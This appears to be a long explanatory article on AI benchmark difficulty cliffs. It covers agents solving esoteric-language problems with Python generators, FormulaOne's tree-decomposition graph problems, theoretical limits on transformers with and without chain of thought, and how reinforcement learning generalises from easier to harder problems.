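|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
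| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

These counts come from the first of three complete runs, and no count varied by more than two problems between runs. Only 20 problems in each language are easy, so GPT-5.4 xhigh must have solved at least 59 of the 60 harder Brainfuck problems. The weakest agents still solved almost nothing in Brainfuck or Befunge-98.

Whitespace, in which every model had scored zero, was now the easiest language for all six agents. With a workspace, an agent can write a small Python program that prints the spaces, tabs and line breaks. Opus 4.6 wrote one before it attempted the first problem. Apart from its invisible characters, Whitespace is a fairly conventional language, with built-in commands for arithmetic and reading and printing numbers.

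With a workspace, EsoLang-Bench also became much better at distinguishing between systems. The scores of six agents span 88.4 percentage points. Published scores for the same agents span 43.5 points on LiveCodeBench, 33.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and only 6.6 on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real faults in Python projects).

The three families of agents used different harnesses, which could have affected the comparison. To check, Sharma and colleagues reran the two strongest agents on Brainfuck and Befunge-98 in a third harness, OpenCode. Each solved only one or two fewer problems per language.

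Leaked answers could also explain the high scores, because the six "hidden" tests were available online with the rest of the benchmark. However, the agents worked in isolated folders and were told not to look for the tests. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and GPT-5.4 from early March, so neither is likely to have trained on a benchmark released in March. According to their records, the agents also wrote programs that failed, then tested and repaired them, which would have been unnecessary if they already had the answers.

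### Python programs that write Brainfuck

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents usually produced long programs by writing Python programs, called generators, that output code in the esoteric language, rather than writing them by hand. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and they had not suggested it in the prompt.

For example, Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, the longest of which had 115 characters. For the fourth problem, adding two integers, it submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed. It then wrote a Python library to generate Brainfuck code, and the generated program, at 24,500 characters, passed all six tests.

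The library keeps a record of which memory cell the program is on. To go from cell 5 to cell 12, it writes seven `>` commands. It also has functions for common operations. For example, Brainfuck has no command for copying a cell, so a copying function writes a version of this pattern:

`[->+>+<<]>>[-<<+>>]`

The first loop copies the original cell's value into each of the two cells to its right, emptying the original. The second loop moves the value in the further cell back to the original, leaving a copy in the nearer one. Other functions store each number as a row of decimal digits with a separate cell for its sign, and add digit by digit with carries. So Opus built the decimal routines that Sharma and Chopra said no amount of iteration could produce. Many hobbyists have written compilers that produce Brainfuck, so the general idea may well have been in Opus's training data.

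A generator also makes small errors less likely and easier to fix. If a model wrote 24,500 characters by hand and averaged one mistake per 10,000, its chance of a perfect program would be about 9%. The generated program is much longer than one a human expert could write, but its length hardly matters because Python repeats a correct pattern without slips. When a test fails, the agent can correct one function and generate the whole program again. It can also reuse the library, which makes later problems easier. Opus used it for the next problem, multiplication, and submitted a generated program of 27,631 bytes.

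The paper's second account of how this began is a transcript from a run with looser rules, in which Opus decided to write a generator as soon as it saw the addition problem. Its first generated program passed two of the six tests, and a revised version, again 24,500 bytes long, passed all six. The accounts differ on whether a failed handwritten program prompted the switch to a generator, but in both Opus succeeded by repairing its tools.

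### What happened without generators

Sharma and colleagues then required the two strongest agents to write the esoteric code directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh fell from 79 to 29. Scores on Befunge-98 also dropped sharply.

The choice of Python made little difference. With generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 Brainfuck problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79.

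To enforce the ban on generators, Sharma and colleagues took away the agents' access to the shell, where they could run any command or script. This also stopped the agents from using scripts to test a program on many inputs at once. Some of the drop may come from losing such other uses of the shell, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of generators alone.

Even so, both agents solved problems beyond the easy tier, where every model and agent had scored zero in March. Only 20 of the 80 problems are easy, so Opus must have solved at least seven harder ones without a generator, and GPT-5.4 at least nine. The higher scores could come from stronger models, better documentation or more opportunities to test and correct a program.

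### Written advice and working code

If a weak agent fails because it hasn't thought of using a generator, telling it to use one should help. Sharma and colleagues turned Opus's approach into detailed written advice and gave it to three weaker agents. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, build reusable functions and test unusual inputs. In another condition, the agents also received helper code, but no solutions to benchmark problems.

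| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference, but the code raised Sonnet to Opus's level on Brainfuck and above it on Befunge-98. Sharma and colleagues conclude that knowing the strategy was not enough for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini, which mainly lacked the ability to write such code themselves.

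The Brainfuck result is less surprising given that the helper code already contained functions for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, the operations Codex had failed at in the easy tier. An agent with these functions can concentrate on the algorithm, which these models handle well in Python. The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain, because the main piece of helper code was a small simulator of the language, and the agents could already run an unlimited number of programs. A simulator in a Python file may have made it easier to test many inputs automatically. Haiku's scores show that some agents can't make use of such code.

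Allowing more local test runs per problem also had an uneven effect. Sharma and colleagues compared limits of 3, 5, 15 and 30 runs with unlimited runs. Opus solved more problems in both languages as the limit rose. Sonnet improved on Befunge-98 but not on Brainfuck, and Haiku stayed near zero throughout.

Opus solved all of the first 20 Brainfuck problems with fewer tokens than Sonnet used, and all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many as Sonnet. The stronger agents therefore did not do better simply by writing more. Once Opus had a working library, each further problem took fewer tokens.

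### Crossing the boundary or going around it

For a strong model in a suitable harness, the cliff above the easy tier was a capability gap. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 319 of the 320 problems in the follow-up, and Opus solved most of them.

The cliff disappeared only when a strong model was free to build and test its own tools. In the first study, Codex and Claude Code could run the interpreter, and Claude Code also had a terminal, but neither solved a problem above the easy tier. In the follow-up, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had the same kind of workspace as the stronger agents but solved only four Brainfuck problems each.

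Critics can reply that an agent that translates from Python has avoided learning Brainfuck, because it can work out the algorithm in a familiar language and needs only a few reliable patterns in Brainfuck. If EsoLang-Bench is meant to measure how well a model reasons in a new language without help, generators bypass the test. Scores are lower without generators, which supports this objection.

But a generator works only if its author understands the target language. Opus had to know how the pointer moves, when a loop ends and what happens when a cell exceeds 255. Human programmers also rely on compilers, and nobody takes that as a sign that they can't reason. For someone who wants a working program in a company's obscure language, it doesn't matter much whether the model writes it directly or uses a generator.

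The Shakespeare results are harder for the critics to explain than the Brainfuck results. Shakespeare was the rarest of the four languages in public code, yet GPT-5.4 xhigh solved all 80 problems in it. Sharma and colleagues report that strong agents could write it directly and did not depend mainly on generators. Shakespeare has built-in ways to read and print whole numbers, so programmers avoid the digit-by-digit work that makes Brainfuck laborious. For the strongest agents, awkward design therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than rarity.

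Rarity may matter more for weaker models. Haiku solved six problems in Shakespeare and 65 in Whitespace, although both languages can handle whole numbers directly. But Shakespeare also has strict rules about who is on stage and whose value each line changes, so this comparison doesn't isolate rarity either. Sharma and colleagues propose building a new language for such tests. If it had a conventional design and no public code, low scores would be much stronger evidence that missing training data causes the cliff.

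## Deep reasoning on familiar material, and what theory says about limits

A difficulty cliff can also appear when both the programming language and the subject are familiar. In *FormulaOne*, a benchmark that the AI company AAI released in July 2025, models write ordinary Python to solve problems about graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. The first release had 100 warm-up problems and 120 hard ones, all from one mathematical family. OpenAI's o3 did reasonably well on the warm-up problems but solved only one of the hard ones, even with ten attempts at each.

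### Graphs that resemble trees

Suppose a region wants to place ambulance stations so that every town either has one or borders a town that does. In graph terms, this means choosing a set of vertices, called a dominating set, so that every other vertex has a chosen neighbour. With 100 towns there are about 10^30 possible choices, and no known method avoids this exponential growth on every graph.

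The problem is much easier if the graph resembles a tree, because an algorithm can then work through it one small piece at a time. A tree decomposition arranges small, overlapping groups of vertices, called bags, in a tree. Each edge of the graph lies inside at least one bag, and the bags containing any given vertex form a connected part of the tree. The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one. *Practical Access to Dynamic Programming on Tree Decompositions* (2018) defines the treewidth of a graph as the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree has treewidth 1, while a square grid of 100 vertices has treewidth 10.

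Dynamic programming solves small parts of a problem first, stores the results in a table and builds the full solution from them. Here the algorithm starts at the outer bags and works inwards. At each step it introduces a vertex, forgets one, or joins two branches that meet. At each bag it stores only what the rest of the graph could still affect.

Courcelle's theorem, from 1990, guarantees that this works for a huge range of problems, including every property that can be written in monadic second-order logic, a formal language for statements about vertices, edges and sets of them. *Exact Algorithms for Multiagent Path Finding with Communication Constraints on Tree-Like Structures* (2024) explains that, for any such property, the exponential part of the running time depends on the treewidth and not on the size of the graph. The FormulaOne team could therefore generate new problems by writing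 new formulas, knowing that an efficient algorithm had to exist. But the theorem's general-purpose algorithm is usually far too slow to run, so someone still has to design a good one for each problem.

### One problem worked through

FormulaOne requires the total weight of all valid sets, but counting the sets for three vertices in a row, a–b–c, is enough to show the method. Each vertex in the current bag has one of three statuses: chosen, covered (not chosen, but with a chosen neighbour) or waiting (neither chosen nor yet covered).

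| Step | Table entries, with the number of sets for each |
|---|---|
| Introduce a | a chosen: 1; a waiting: 1 |
| Introduce b | both chosen: 1; a chosen, b covered: 1; a covered, b chosen: 1; both waiting: 1 |
| Forget a | b chosen: 2; b covered: 1 |
| Introduce c | both chosen: 2; b chosen, c covered: 2; b covered, c chosen: 1; b covered, c waiting: 1 |

When the algorithm forgets a, it discards the entry in which a is still waiting, because no later vertex can be a's neighbour. At the end it discards the entry in which c is still waiting, which leaves five sets: {b}, {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}.

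The saving comes from the third step. Once a is out of view, {b} and {a, b} are equivalent for the rest of the graph, so they share an entry. A row of a million vertices would never need more than nine entries at once.

### What makes the harder problems hard

If the chosen vertices must instead be connected to one another and number at least four, the algorithm has to record which chosen vertices in the bag are already linked through forgotten ones, how many vertices it has chosen, and whether a separate piece has no vertices left in the bag. Leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5, made several mistakes on this problem. They rejected sets that were still disconnected but that later vertices could have connected. They kept exact counts above four, which raises the running time from linear to cubic. They also counted the shared vertices twice at joins.

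Other problems depend on a mathematical observation. In one, the chosen part of the graph must contain no odd cycle and no induced path of three edges (four vertices in a line with no other edges among them). Tracking the two conditions separately needs a very large table. But a graph without such paths has an odd cycle only if it has a triangle, and every triangle lies entirely inside some bag. A solver who notices this can check the odd-cycle condition with almost no extra work.

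Even the FormulaOne team made an error in the full solution it printed to show how intricate these algorithms are. The problem concerns cluster graphs, which consist of separate groups with every possible edge inside each group and none between groups. The task is to find sets of vertices that form a cluster graph but would stop forming one if any other vertex were added. On the path x–u–z, the set {x, z} qualifies, because adding u would put x and z in the same group without an edge between them. For the unchosen vertex u, the printed algorithm records only whether adding it would already break the pattern. If the algorithm discards x before it reaches z, it has no record that u had a chosen neighbour, so it wrongly rejects the set. This need not affect the scores, since the benchmark checks submissions on small graphs by brute force.

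### The scores of July 2025

The team gave the models a lot of help. It supplied the tree decomposition and the code that moves through it, so a model had to write only five functions. The prompt included three worked examples from areas where models struggled, and solutions could run for up to 100 times the expected time. AAI used each model's highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Attempts per problem | Hard problems solved, out of 120 |
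|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| o3-Pro | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 1 | 0 |

All four did substantially better on the warm-up problems, so the format alone cannot explain the near-zero scores.

The team conjectured that the hard problems are difficult because they take about 15 interdependent reasoning steps. A model that got 99% of steps right would solve 86% of such problems at the first attempt. For a model to solve only one problem in 120 within ten attempts, its success rate per step would have to be about 62%, assuming the steps are independent and equally difficult. At that rate, it would solve 63% of five-step problems within ten attempts. A moderate difference in depth could therefore produce the whole cliff, but only if the individual steps are hard. The Tower of Hanoi is different because each step is easy but there are hundreds of them.

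FormulaOne is also a useful comparison with EsoLang-Bench because an unfamiliar language cannot explain the drop in scores. The paper describes the material as well within the models' training distribution. That is plausible for graph theory, logic and Python, but less certain for the solutions. Textbooks explain how to find dominating sets on tree-like graphs, but a newly generated formula may have no published solution. The models could therefore be less familiar with solutions to the hard problems than with solutions to the warm-up ones, and that is the kind of familiarity that matters most.

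The team also wrote that the gap was fundamental and went beyond prompt engineering. The generous prompt is good evidence that the gap goes beyond prompt engineering, but it doesn't show that the gap is fundamental, because each attempt was a single response and the models could not test and repair their code. An agent would quickly find many of the mistakes described above if it compared its program with a brute-force search on small graphs. The team suggested that systematic search might help, and proposed using the problems as training material.

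AAI later sorted the benchmark into three tiers. Shallow and Deeper run from moderate to challenging problems, and Deepest is research-level. The July 2025 scores come from models several generations older than those of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do.

### Three meanings of "limit"

People who call a cliff a limit may mean any of three things, and each has a different remedy.

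| Meaning | What could remove the failure |
|---|---|
| No computer can solve the problem in a reasonable time | An easier version of the problem |
| The architecture cannot express a solution | Another architecture, or room for intermediate steps |
| The model has not learned a solution | Better training, a stronger model or tools |

Only the last of these is a capability gap.

Intractability cannot explain the FormulaOne scores, because every problem comes with a description of a workable algorithm. The team connects many of its problems to the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that, roughly, no method for Boolean satisfiability is much faster in the worst case than trying every combination. But the connection concerns improvements on the best known algorithms. For dominating sets, the three statuses per vertex give a table of up to 3^(w+1) entries at width w. Lokshtanov,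 Marx and Saurabh (2011), in *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth Are Probably Optimal*, proved that if the conjecture holds, no algorithm can replace the 3 with a smaller number, but a model doesn't need to do this to pass the benchmark.

The architecture is not a convincing explanation either. Theorems about what transformers can express concern problems that can grow without bound, but the benchmark has only 120 hard problems. A large enough transformer could in principle store 120 programs and print the right one for each problem. That would not count as reasoning, but it would earn a perfect score, so no such theorem rules one out.

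### What a transformer can compute with and without steps

A transformer passes its input through the same number of layers however long the input is. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the fixed number of layers is a disadvantage on tasks where each step depends on the one before.

Suppose five cups sit in a row and each instruction in a list rearranges them. A person asked where each cup ends up can update the positions after every instruction, but a transformer that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of all the instructions within its fixed number of layers.

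Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that such a transformer can compute nothing outside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are switched on. Most complexity theorists believe that tracking five cups through arbitrarily long lists lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. (With four cups or fewer, the task is inside.)

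If the model is allowed to write intermediate steps, it can use each result as input to later steps, which largely removes the restriction. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) worked out how much expressive power this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Intermediate steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
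| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Includes any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking five cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They proved that with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. They also trained small transformers on serial tasks, including rearrangements like those of the cups. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

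### Assumptions about precision, length and learning

The results depend on how precisely the transformer stores numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. Li, Liu and colleagues show that if the number of bits is fixed, a transformer that answers at once is confined to a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates. An unconditional proof shows that such a transformer cannot tell whether an arbitrarily long string of digits contains an odd number of ones.

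Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰, so it is within the limit under one of these two assumptions and beyond it under the other. Real models do not show which assumption is right, because they use a fixed number of bits and also have a maximum input length. Twenty bits are enough to number a million positions, so logarithmic growth is not unrealistic at the lengths people use.

Length matters even more, because the theorems cover what happens as inputs grow without bound and rarely give the size at which a particular model must fail. For the cups, that size may be enormous. A transformer could combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million. If each round needed a few layers, a model with 100 layers could handle far more instructions than most people would ever give it. The outlook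 is worse for problems with no known shortcut of this kind, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit whose gates depend on one another in a long chain.

The positive results are also limited, because they prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. In the construction by Li, Liu and colleagues, the transformer's internal width grows slowly with the length of the input, so the result does not describe one fixed model that works at every length. A chain of thought of polynomial length may also be much longer than a commercial model can write.

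### The claim that transformers fail at composition

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for a limit in *Faith and Fate*. They studied tasks that require combining many small steps: multiplying long numbers, solving logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total without taking two adjacent numbers. The last task is closely related to the FormulaOne problems, since a list is a graph of treewidth 1.

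Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and that accuracy fell steeply as the numbers got longer. When they trained GPT-3 on large sets of examples, it became nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Models did better when parts of the required calculation had appeared in training. Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of familiar calculations instead of learning a general procedure. They also argued on theoretical grounds that errors accumulate until failure is almost certain.

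This was good evidence about the models of 2023, but multiplication was a poor example of a lasting limit. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a method that first trains a model to write out its working, then removes the written steps a few at a time. With this method GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers without visible working, with up to 99% accuracy, whereas ordinary training had not taken it beyond four digits.

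Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that ordinary training settles on a solution that misses the connections between distant digits. When they added a training signal that rewarded the model for keeping track of running sums, a small transformer learned the task. The architecture could express the solution, but the usual training method did not find it.

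These studies are stronger evidence against the claim about multiplication than against the claim about general procedures, because a model that handles nine digits may still fail at twenty. The theoretical argument is also weaker than it was. It assumes that models do not recover from mistakes, but checking and voting can help them recover, and Raju and Netrapalli offer a rival explanation of the decline with length, which is that noise accumulates.

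### Do the observed cliffs match the theorems?

If a theorem of this kind explains a cliff, success should depend on the number of layers, and the cliff should move or disappear when the model is allowed to write out its steps. The small transformers that Li, Liu and colleagues trained fit this description quite well, as does the retrieval task mentioned earlier, which a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve.

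The restriction on models that must answer at once doesn't explain the cliffs in the benchmarks discussed so far. The reasoning models in the Apple study could write tens of thousands of tokens before answering, so the restriction didn't apply to them, but their accuracy still collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at seven to nine disks. A simple rule gives each next move in that puzzle, so no known theorem puts a boundary at eight disks. In EsoLang-Bench, the cliff disappeared for the strongest agents when they could build and test tools.

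Sudoku looks like a better candidate. *BeyondBench* (2025), a benchmark that generates algorithmic puzzles of adjustable size, reports accuracy of 80–90% on 4×4 grids and below 10% on 9×9 grids. Sudoku on grids of arbitrary size is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every puzzle in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with grid size. But this doesn't explain failure at a fixed size such as 9×9, where ordinary programs solve puzzles in a fraction of a second. A large drop between the two sizes is not surprising, since there are 288 ways to fill in a 4×4 grid correctly and about 6.7 × 10^21 ways to fill in a 9×9 one.

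*BeyondBench* attributes such collapses to current models' lack of systematic state management and backtracking. Its other results suggest that this is more likely something the models have not learned than something the architecture cannot do. Scores on some tasks decline gradually instead of collapsing, and on the hard suite GPT-5 scored 72% while GPT-OSS-120B, the best open-weight model tested, scored 59%. A theoretical limit on all transformers would not explain this gap unless the models differed in depth or in how many steps they could write.

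## Whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones

The FormulaOne team suggested training models on its problems, but under the usual method a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. Whether training can remove a difficulty cliff therefore depends largely on whether practice on problems a model can already solve helps it with harder ones. Most experiments use open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The results are therefore better evidence of how training changes which problems a model can solve than of which problems the leading models can solve now.

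### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each problem K times, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The update depends on each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_K) / K

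If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and so is the update. (The update is also zero if all eight succeed, but then there is little left to learn.)

The chance that a group contains at least one success is the model's pass@K on that problem. For groups of eight:

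| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success | Groups needed, on average, to get one with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 34% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |

If these were a model's success rates in three tiers, nearly every easy problem would provide feedback, but hardly any hard problem would. Training could then raise scores on the easy tier without changing those on the hard tier, which would make the cliff steeper. Larger groups of attempts help, but at a success rate of 0.1%, all the attempts in a group of 128 would still fail 88% of the time.

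Failed groups are common. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in a large mathematics collection, even with 32 attempts at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no successful attempt and a model's performance. This doesn't show that the lack of feedback from failed groups caused the poor performance, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

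If practice on easy problems raised the success rate on hard ones to a few per cent, the hard problems would start to provide feedback themselves. Qu and colleagues tested this by training a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones. At first it improved faster on the hard problems than a model trained on them alone, but it ended up solving fewer of them. They attribute this to training favouring problems on which the model already earns rewards, at the expense of the others.

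### Four tiers of a school mathematics contest

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem of missing feedback because the model learns to reproduce worked solutions and doesn't have to solve any problems itself first. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions written by DeepSeek R1 and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME contest.

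| Tier | No extra training | 1,000 solutions | 20,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 problems) | 71.9% | 98.4% | 96.9% |
| Medium (10) | 13.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Hard (12) | 1.0% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Extremely hard (4) | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |

The model scored lower on the medium tier than on the easy tier because it lacked a capability, but training on about a thousand solutions was enough to close the gap. The branch of mathematics the solutions came from made little difference. The model needed to learn to write long solutions and check them, as R1 does.

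Progress in the hard tier was more gradual. Sun, Zhou and colleagues partly attribute this to accumulated errors. They split one geometry problem into four sub-questions and multiplied a model's success rates on them, which gave a predicted success rate of 33% on the whole problem. The model solved it in three of eight attempts.

They conclude that the extremely hard tier shows fundamental limitations in current models. The evidence for this is weak, because the tier has only four problems, which were selected because models failed them. R1 itself scored 9.4% on them, and STILL-3, a model that can run Python, scored 25%. The results do show that training on more solutions of the same kind hardly helped.

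### Longer versions of familiar problems

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems from 40 templates with adjustable complexity. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on levels 1 and 2, then tested it on level 3. Accuracy at level 3 rose by 53 percentage points on logic puzzles but only 8 in geometry. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy rose from 6% to 10%. At level 5 of that task, accuracy stayed at 3% even when the training included levels 1 to 4.

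In a programming experiment, the gains also shrank as the gap in difficulty between training and test problems grew. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced the DELTA benchmark in *RL Grokking Recipe*. One of its tasks is to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside polygons. After they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on only the simplest tier, it passed 70–85% of new problems in that tier, 50–75% in the next, 15–50% in the third and less than 10% in the fourth. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found the same pattern across six benchmarks and ten bands of difficulty.

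The models may still have learned something general, because the same improvement in accuracy per step can raise scores much less in the harder tier. If training raised accuracy per step from 90% to 95%, success on ten-step problems would rise from 35% to 60%, but on 50-step problems only from 0.5% to 8%.

The training method matters too. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small planning problems generally got better at larger ones, except with plain supervised fine-tuning. GRPO helped most. Overall, there is good support for generalisation to somewhat longer or larger problems, but much less for a jump of several tiers.

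### New combinations of familiar skills

In another experiment, OMEGA trained the model on two skills separately and tested it on problems that needed both. The model got much better at most of the separate skills but hardly any better at combining them. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve its results on problems that combined the two.

DELTA gave a much more positive result. After practising one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving container, the model passed 60–70% of the tests on several new combinations, compared with almost none before training. DELTA suggests that code is easier to combine because a program can merge two modules without a new line of reasoning. That is plausible, but the two experiments also used different models.

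Later work suggests that a model needs some practice at combining steps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), each problem was a chain of smaller ones in which every answer fed into the next. A model that could solve the individual parts made no progress from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts unless it had first seen worked examples with two parts. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%.

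### Problems that need a new idea

OMEGA also includes problems that look familiar but need a different method. In training, the model might count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. In the test, the model must count the n-letter words that can be made from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases is impractical for large n, and subtracting the impossible words from the total is quicker. With unlimited letters there would be 3^n words, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

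Training raised scores on the familiar problems, but scores on most of these new ones stayed near zero. In one category they rose by 10 points, because the old method still worked on some of the simpler problems. On problems about the rank of a matrix, accuracy fell from 70% to about 40%, which suggests that training had made the model rely too heavily on the method it had practised. In DELTA, the model's scores also stayed near zero on bouncing problems whose starting conditions make the motion repeat exactly.

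These results don't support the idea that practice with one method leads a small model to discover another. But they don't show that the model couldn't learn the new method, since the training never rewarded it for doing so.

### Learning from a score of zero

The clearest case of training across a boundary comes from another part of DELTA, based on the 2010 computer game Manufactoria. The player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun, Cao and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories, so no model could already have been trained on programs in it. The task is unfamiliar to models in much the same way as the esoteric languages with little public code.

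In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO did not improve the model because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, but it still wrote almost no fully correct programs. When the researchers switched back to all-or-nothing rewards, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

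The model still received some feedback during the long plateau. Each training step included 768 attempts, so a success rate of 0.01% would produce about 35 correct programs over 450 steps. If training had stopped at step 400, the results would have looked like a cliff.

Starting with partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of problems, the model trained this way never wrote a fully correct program. Easier problems could replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Practice on recognising patterns led to success on the original family, but practice on treating colours as binary digits did not, although the two kinds were about equally difficult.

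Researchers have found other ways to get a model's first success on a hard problem. Qu and colleagues gave the model the opening of a human solution during training and asked it to continue. It then solved about 10% more of the hard problems without help than after standard training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts how much of the solution the model sees, to keep its success rate near a chosen target. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote hard problems in easier formats and trained the model on its own correct reasoning from those versions. The original problems had yielded no correct reasoning to train on. The model then scored 11.1% on them after practising on questions with four answer choices, 15.5% after questions with ten choices and 18.9% after fill-in-the-blank questions.

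### New abilities or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually try to settle this by comparing pass@k before and after training, with k in the hundreds. The argument is that if the original model can solve a problem within 256 attempts, it already had the ability, and training only made it succeed more often.

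An invented example with two problems shows how the comparison can reverse:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

The trained model is far better on one attempt, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the original models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at k = 128. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. But a model trained on solutions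 from a stronger model stayed ahead of the original at every k.

Lucky guesses do not explain the result. A wrong program is very unlikely to pass all its tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on 25 of the hardest problems and found that the original model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also argue that the original model could have written the trained model's solutions, because it assigns them high probability. This evidence is weaker, since they tested only two problems.

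The replies mostly accept the measurements but dispute their interpretation. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable, so the total can fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. Some of these changes could be due to chance. If a model solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts, it has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the problem can easily look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next even if the model hasn't changed. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that the lost problems are mainly ones the original model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before the model finds a correct one.

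*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position that makes part of the dispute seem to be about how a "new ability" is defined. Suppose a problem takes 15 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts is under 1%. If training raises accuracy per step to 90%, the model will succeed on 21% of single attempts. It has then gained a new ability by the pass@256 test, even though it could already do every step some of the time.

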